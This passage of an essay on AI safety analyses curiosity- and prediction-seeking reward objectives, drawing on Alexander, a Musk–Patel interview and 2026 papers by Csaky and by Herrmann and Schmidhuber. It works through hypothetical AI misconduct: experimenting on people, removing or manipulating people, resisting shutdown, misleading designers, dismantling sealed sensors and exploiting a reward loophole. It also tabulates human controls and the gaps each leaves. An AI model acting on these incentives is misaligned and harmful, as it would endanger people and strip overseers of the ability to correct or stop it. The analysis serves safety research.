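Even if the AI still found people interesting, it might not treat them well. Alexander objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this is usually bad for the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then simulate the rest using little compute. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* adds that such an AI might leave people in poverty to see what they do in extreme conditions, or stop ageing for only a few so that it could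 study a society with an immortal elite.

These examples are speculative, but the reward does favour experiments. Suppose an AI knows that lonely people are often ill, and considers it equally likely that loneliness causes illness or that illness causes loneliness. If both explanations predict the same records, reading more records won't tell it which is right. Isolating a randomly chosen half of a town could give it nearly all of the one bit it needs to decide between them. Human researchers might want that information too, but sympathy and ethics committees stop them from running the experiment, and a reward measured in bits includes no such restraint.

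Observers can also spoil what they want to see by interfering with it, which is why naturalists watch animals from hides. An AI studying ordinary human life would therefore have a reason to leave some people undisturbed, but that reason wouldn't extend to everyone.

Musk concedes part of the objection when he compares humans with chimpanzees. Patel had remarked that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't expanding chimpanzees' territory. Musk answered that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones instead. A reserve keeps a species alive, but somebody else decides where it lives and how much land it has. People also protect chimpanzees partly out of sympathy, which an AI wouldn't acquire just by being curious.

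Musk relies on truthfulness as well as curiosity. He argues that a deluded AI can't discover new physics or build working machines, and he calls reality the best verifier. Patel objects that Soviet and Nazi physicists also made real discoveries, so seeking the truth about physics doesn't guarantee good values. He adds that an AI could understand an engine perfectly and still lie to people about it. A badly designed engine will fail when tested, but people often see only a report of the test, and an agent that controls the report can manipulate what they see, just as a robot that controls its camera can manipulate what it sees.

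It is also hard to train an AI to be curious in the intended way. Alexander explains that developers reward behaviour that looks curious, such as uncovering lost cities or sending probes to distant moons, but many different goals would produce that behaviour. One AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if it emptied the solar system. Another might be curious only about things that already exist, and might stop people having children because children make things more complicated.

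*maximal curiousity is not useful* concludes that the plan is about as hard as giving an AI human values directly. People are far more curious about gossip than about the electrons in a carbon atom, so their curiosity reflects their values. Developers would have to reconcile many people's preferences for some truths over others, turn them into a training objective, and check that the AI had adopted them. The alignment problem is usually described the same way, with "outcomes" in place of "truths".

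### People as a source of error

People are a problem for a prediction-seeking agent because they behave unpredictably and can switch it off, after which it makes no more correct predictions. The agent could withdraw into a closed room, make people more predictable, or remove them.

Suppose a robot gets 1 for each correct prediction, and at every step there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody permanently switches it off. Its options, with invented numbers, are:

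- **Stay among people:** it predicts correctly 90% of the time.
- **Withdraw:** it goes into a closed room at once and predicts everything correctly until somebody switches it off.
- **Make people predictable:** it spends 1,000 steps persuading people to follow a routine and leave it alone, and is right 90% of the time meanwhile. It is then right 99% of the time, and the risk of a shutdown falls to 1 in 10 million per step.
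- **Remove people:** it spends 10,000 steps on an attempt, again with 90% accuracy. The attempt succeeds half the time, after which the robot is always right and nobody can stop it. If the attempt fails, people switch it off.

The expected number of correct predictions depends on how far ahead the robot plans:

| Option | Plans 1,000 steps ahead | Plans 1,000,000 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Stay among people | 896 | 90,000 |
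| Withdraw | 995 | 100,000 |
| Make people predictable | 896 | 933,000 |
| Remove people | 896 | 456,000 |

With the shorter horizon, the robot withdraws because it wouldn't run long enough to benefit from dealing with people. Persuasion becomes the better choice at about 6,700 steps. With a horizon of a million steps, the closed room is a poor option because somebody will probably open it within about the first 100,000.

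Persuasion beats removal here mainly because it is quicker and less risky. If persuasion reduced the risk of a shutdown only to 1 in a million, removal would be better whenever its chance of success exceeded about 68%. The ranking therefore depends on what the robot can do, and neither its objective nor its horizon makes the less violent option reliably better. Russell claims that recommender systems change their users' tastes, which would be a mild, unplanned way of making people predictable.

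Other agents may have a weaker version of the same incentive. *Simplifying the environment*, a short forum post, proposes that making the environment more predictable is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any other goal, as self-preservation and gathering resources do. For example, a delivery robot with no interest in prediction for its own sake would still finish its rounds sooner if nobody else used the streets. The post limits the idea to changes that also suit the agent's goals. The robot would gain nothing by emptying the houses, because it would lose its customers, but a prediction-seeking agent would not have this reason to keep people around.

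An AI asked to understand the world instead of predicting it could still have a reason to change it, because some worlds are easier to understand than others. Suppose designers score the agent on the proportion of important facts about a town that it knows. If it knows 900 out of 1,000, it can reach 100% by learning the other 100 or by getting rid of the people those 100 facts are about. A uniform town that never changed would also take less work to keep up with.

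Rewarding gains in understanding instead of the level of understanding would remove this incentive, because a simplified town offers less to learn. But it would bring back the incentive to experiment on people or to manufacture things to learn. How an agent acquires its motives also matters. A model that learned to answer questions about the internet without being able to edit it would not necessarily start editing it once it could.

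### A safe predictor that does little

There is also an argument that an agent which only minimised prediction error would be safe. If the agent had a large record of how people have behaved, and acted in whatever way was most probable by that record, taking over the world would be very improbable, because hardly anyone in the record attempts it and nobody succeeds. The agent would behave like an ordinary person even if it saw how to take over.

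This argument is consistent with the danger of the closed room because the two agents minimise different errors. The agent in the room compares its forecasts with its own future observations, so it can reduce its error by making those observations simpler. The imitating agent compares its behaviour with a fixed record, which its actions can't change.

The drawback is that such an agent would do little that people can't already do, and people build advanced AI largely to do what they can't. A cheap, tireless copy of an average office worker would still find plenty of buyers, but developers who wanted new medicines or better engines would be tempted to replace the record with a description of the result they wanted. The agent would then minimise the difference between the world and that description. This is equivalent to giving it a goal, as with the fixed predictions in the dark-room dispute,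 and the argument from ordinary human behaviour no longer applies.

### Why a withdrawn agent might resist shutdown

An agent that sits in a closed room predicting black frames may still resist shutdown. In the example above, the robot that plans a million steps ahead would get only a tenth of the possible reward if it stayed in its room, because somebody would eventually switch it off. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent protected its code for a similar reason. Musk told Patel that "You can't understand the universe if you don't exist". He meant this as a reason for an AI to preserve intelligence in general, but it is equally a reason for the AI to keep itself running.

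The incentive to prevent being switched off requires a long horizon. An agent that counts only the next few steps loses almost nothing if somebody switches it off later, so it wouldn't spend thousands of steps preventing it.

It also requires the agent to know that somebody can interrupt it. An agent can't observe its own permanent shutdown, so it has to infer the possibility, for example by seeing another machine stop or by noticing that a clock has jumped forward. An agent that went into its room very early might know too little about people to worry about them. But a long run without interruptions wouldn't necessarily reassure an agent that had thought of the possibility. If it started by considering every rate of interruption equally likely and ran for 100,000 steps uninterrupted, Bayes' rule would still give it only about a 9% chance of running uninterrupted for another million.

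The robot's incentive to avoid shutdown also depends on how designers score the time afterwards. It gets 1 for each correct prediction, so it loses reward when it stops. If designers instead had it minimise its total log loss, stopping would be as good as predicting perfectly, because an agent that is off adds no loss. A robot that expected a loss of 0.1 bits per step for a million steps could avoid 100,000 bits of loss by getting somebody to switch it off.

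In principle, designers could aim between these extremes and make the agent indifferent to being switched off by crediting it, at shutdown, with the reward it expected to earn by continuing. If the credit is too small, the agent resists shutdown, and if it is too large, the agent tries to provoke it. The designers would therefore need a good estimate of the agent's expectations, and the agent might have a reason to mislead them.

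### What people can keep hold of

People can control five parts of such a system, and each of them blocks different shortcuts:

| What people control | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data count | Reward for static, encrypted strings and other unwanted data | Manufactured data that resemble the approved kind |
| A protected test set | Apparent progress on data that the agent chose or made | Fitting the test through repeated scores, or breaking into it |
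| The sensors | Curtains, forged pictures and delusion boxes | Locked doors, emptied rooms and people who follow routines |
| The horizon | Plans that pay off only after a long time | Any shortcut within easy reach |
| The power to stop the agent | Further use of a shortcut that people have noticed | Harm before anyone notices, and resistance if the agent expects to be stopped |

People can protect the score by choosing the data and controlling the test set and the sensors. But a robot with a sealed camera and an untouched test set could still treat people badly if doing so improved its predictions or had no effect on its predictions. Only the agent's planning horizon and people's power to stop it limit its behaviour more broadly.

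In the example with four options, a horizon below about 6,700 steps removes the incentive to influence people. But shortening the horizon also means giving up long projects. Krueger and colleagues also found in tests that setting the weight on future rewards to zero doesn't reliably produce a short-sighted agent, so designers would have to check how far ahead the trained agent actually plans.

The power to stop an agent is the most general protection because people don't need to foresee which shortcut the agent will take. But it only works if people are willing to use it, and an agent might persuade them to leave it running. It is also of little use if people can't tell what the agent is doing. Musk told Patel that xAI was working on "debuggers" that would trace a model's mistake or attempted deception back to its origin in training, and he praised Anthropic, a competitor, for its work on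 looking inside models.

Alexander's main practical advice is to build an AI that follows orders rather than one that is curious from the start, because developers can order an obedient AI to be curious and still tell it to stop if it begins to harm people. He concedes that this leaves the question of who gives the orders, but expects many people with many AIs to be safer than one permanent goal.

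Musk is much less confident that people can keep this power. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, reports that Musk told staff at the software company Cursor that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it first. Landymore objects that it shouldn't matter who builds something nobody can control. It could matter if the builder's initial choices have a lasting influence, as Musk's argument about values assumes. But his argument depends entirely on getting the values right before people lose control, and he describes the outcome only as likely.

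Some of Elon Musk's practical advice is about data. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that when Walter Isaacson asked him in October what people should do if they might no longer be in charge, he said they should put fewer dystopian scenes about AI on the internet. He presumably worries that a model trained on such stories may imitate them. Removing them might help with that, but it wouldn't change what a reward for prediction or learning encourages.

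### Two programmes from 2026

Two research programmes published in 2026 make nearly opposite choices about which of these controls to give up. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want their learning cycle to run without people filtering the material, designing a curriculum or supplying synthetic data, so people would give up most of their control over which data count. But the cycle could run inside a closed computer, so people could still keep control of the sensors, a protected test set and the off switch, although their theory doesn't require any of these.

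In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) wants people to remain part of a human–tool system that helps them to sense, understand and act. He thinks AI is most useful as part of such a system, and he warns that greater capability isn't enough if the result is hard to steer. Yet he also wants the agent to develop in physical reality, "not in a computer sandbox". The paper is a working draft that proposes experiments but reports no results.

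Csaky's agent earns reward for learning progress and pays for observation, movement, computation and memory. The progress reward for an update to the model is

$$L(\theta_{\text{old}};\, D) - L(\theta_{\text{new}};\, D),$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the models just before and after the update, $D$ contains the next $H$ observations, and $L$ is the total log loss on them. Scoring the update on later observations avoids rewarding the model for memorising what it has just seen. But the agent's actions influence those later observations, and in Csaky's formula the way the model updates is itself open to optimisation.

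The formula leaves a loophole that Csaky doesn't discuss. Suppose $H$ is 100 and the model can hold only one of two tunes at a time. The agent retrains its model on one tune and plays that tune for 100 steps, then does the same with the other. If the model loses 1 bit per step when it holds the wrong tune and nothing when it holds the right one, every switch earns 100 bits. After a thousand switches the agent knows no more than it did after the first. The costs would prevent this only if they exceeded 100 bits per switch, which would also discourage much genuine learning. A sealed audit would close the loophole.

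Csaky also expects curiosity to push an agent to become more capable. If poor sensors, weak actuators or too little memory limit its learning, the agent should put resources into improving whichever limits it most. He calls this process of reducing the barriers between the agent and its environment "unification", and predicts that an agent able to modify its own interfaces will continue it until the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Some of those barriers may be safety measures, such as a sealed camera housing or a restricted internet connection. These would also limit the agent's learning, so it would have the same incentive to remove them.

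In the plan, people are both partners and part of the environment. Csaky notes that language becomes much more valuable when other agents and humans are around, because communication can change their behaviour. The agent should communicate when the expected gain in prediction, control or coordination exceeds the cost. This would include asking a colleague for help, but also persuading people to become more predictable. The objective contains only learning progress and the agent's costs, not what people want, so the idea of a human–tool system affects the agent only if designers build it in some other way.

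Csaky doesn't discuss safety separately, but he acknowledges that prediction, control and success at a task often diverge, and that human-like limitations don't automatically make an AI safe. His planned experiments could still provide useful evidence about safety. In the simplest one, an agent in a small grid world has a limited budget for observing, acting and thinking, which designers may also let it spend on improving its own sensors and actions. Adding a simulated person with an off switch would show whether the agent also spends its budget on keeping the person away from the switch, and how long its horizon has to be before it does.
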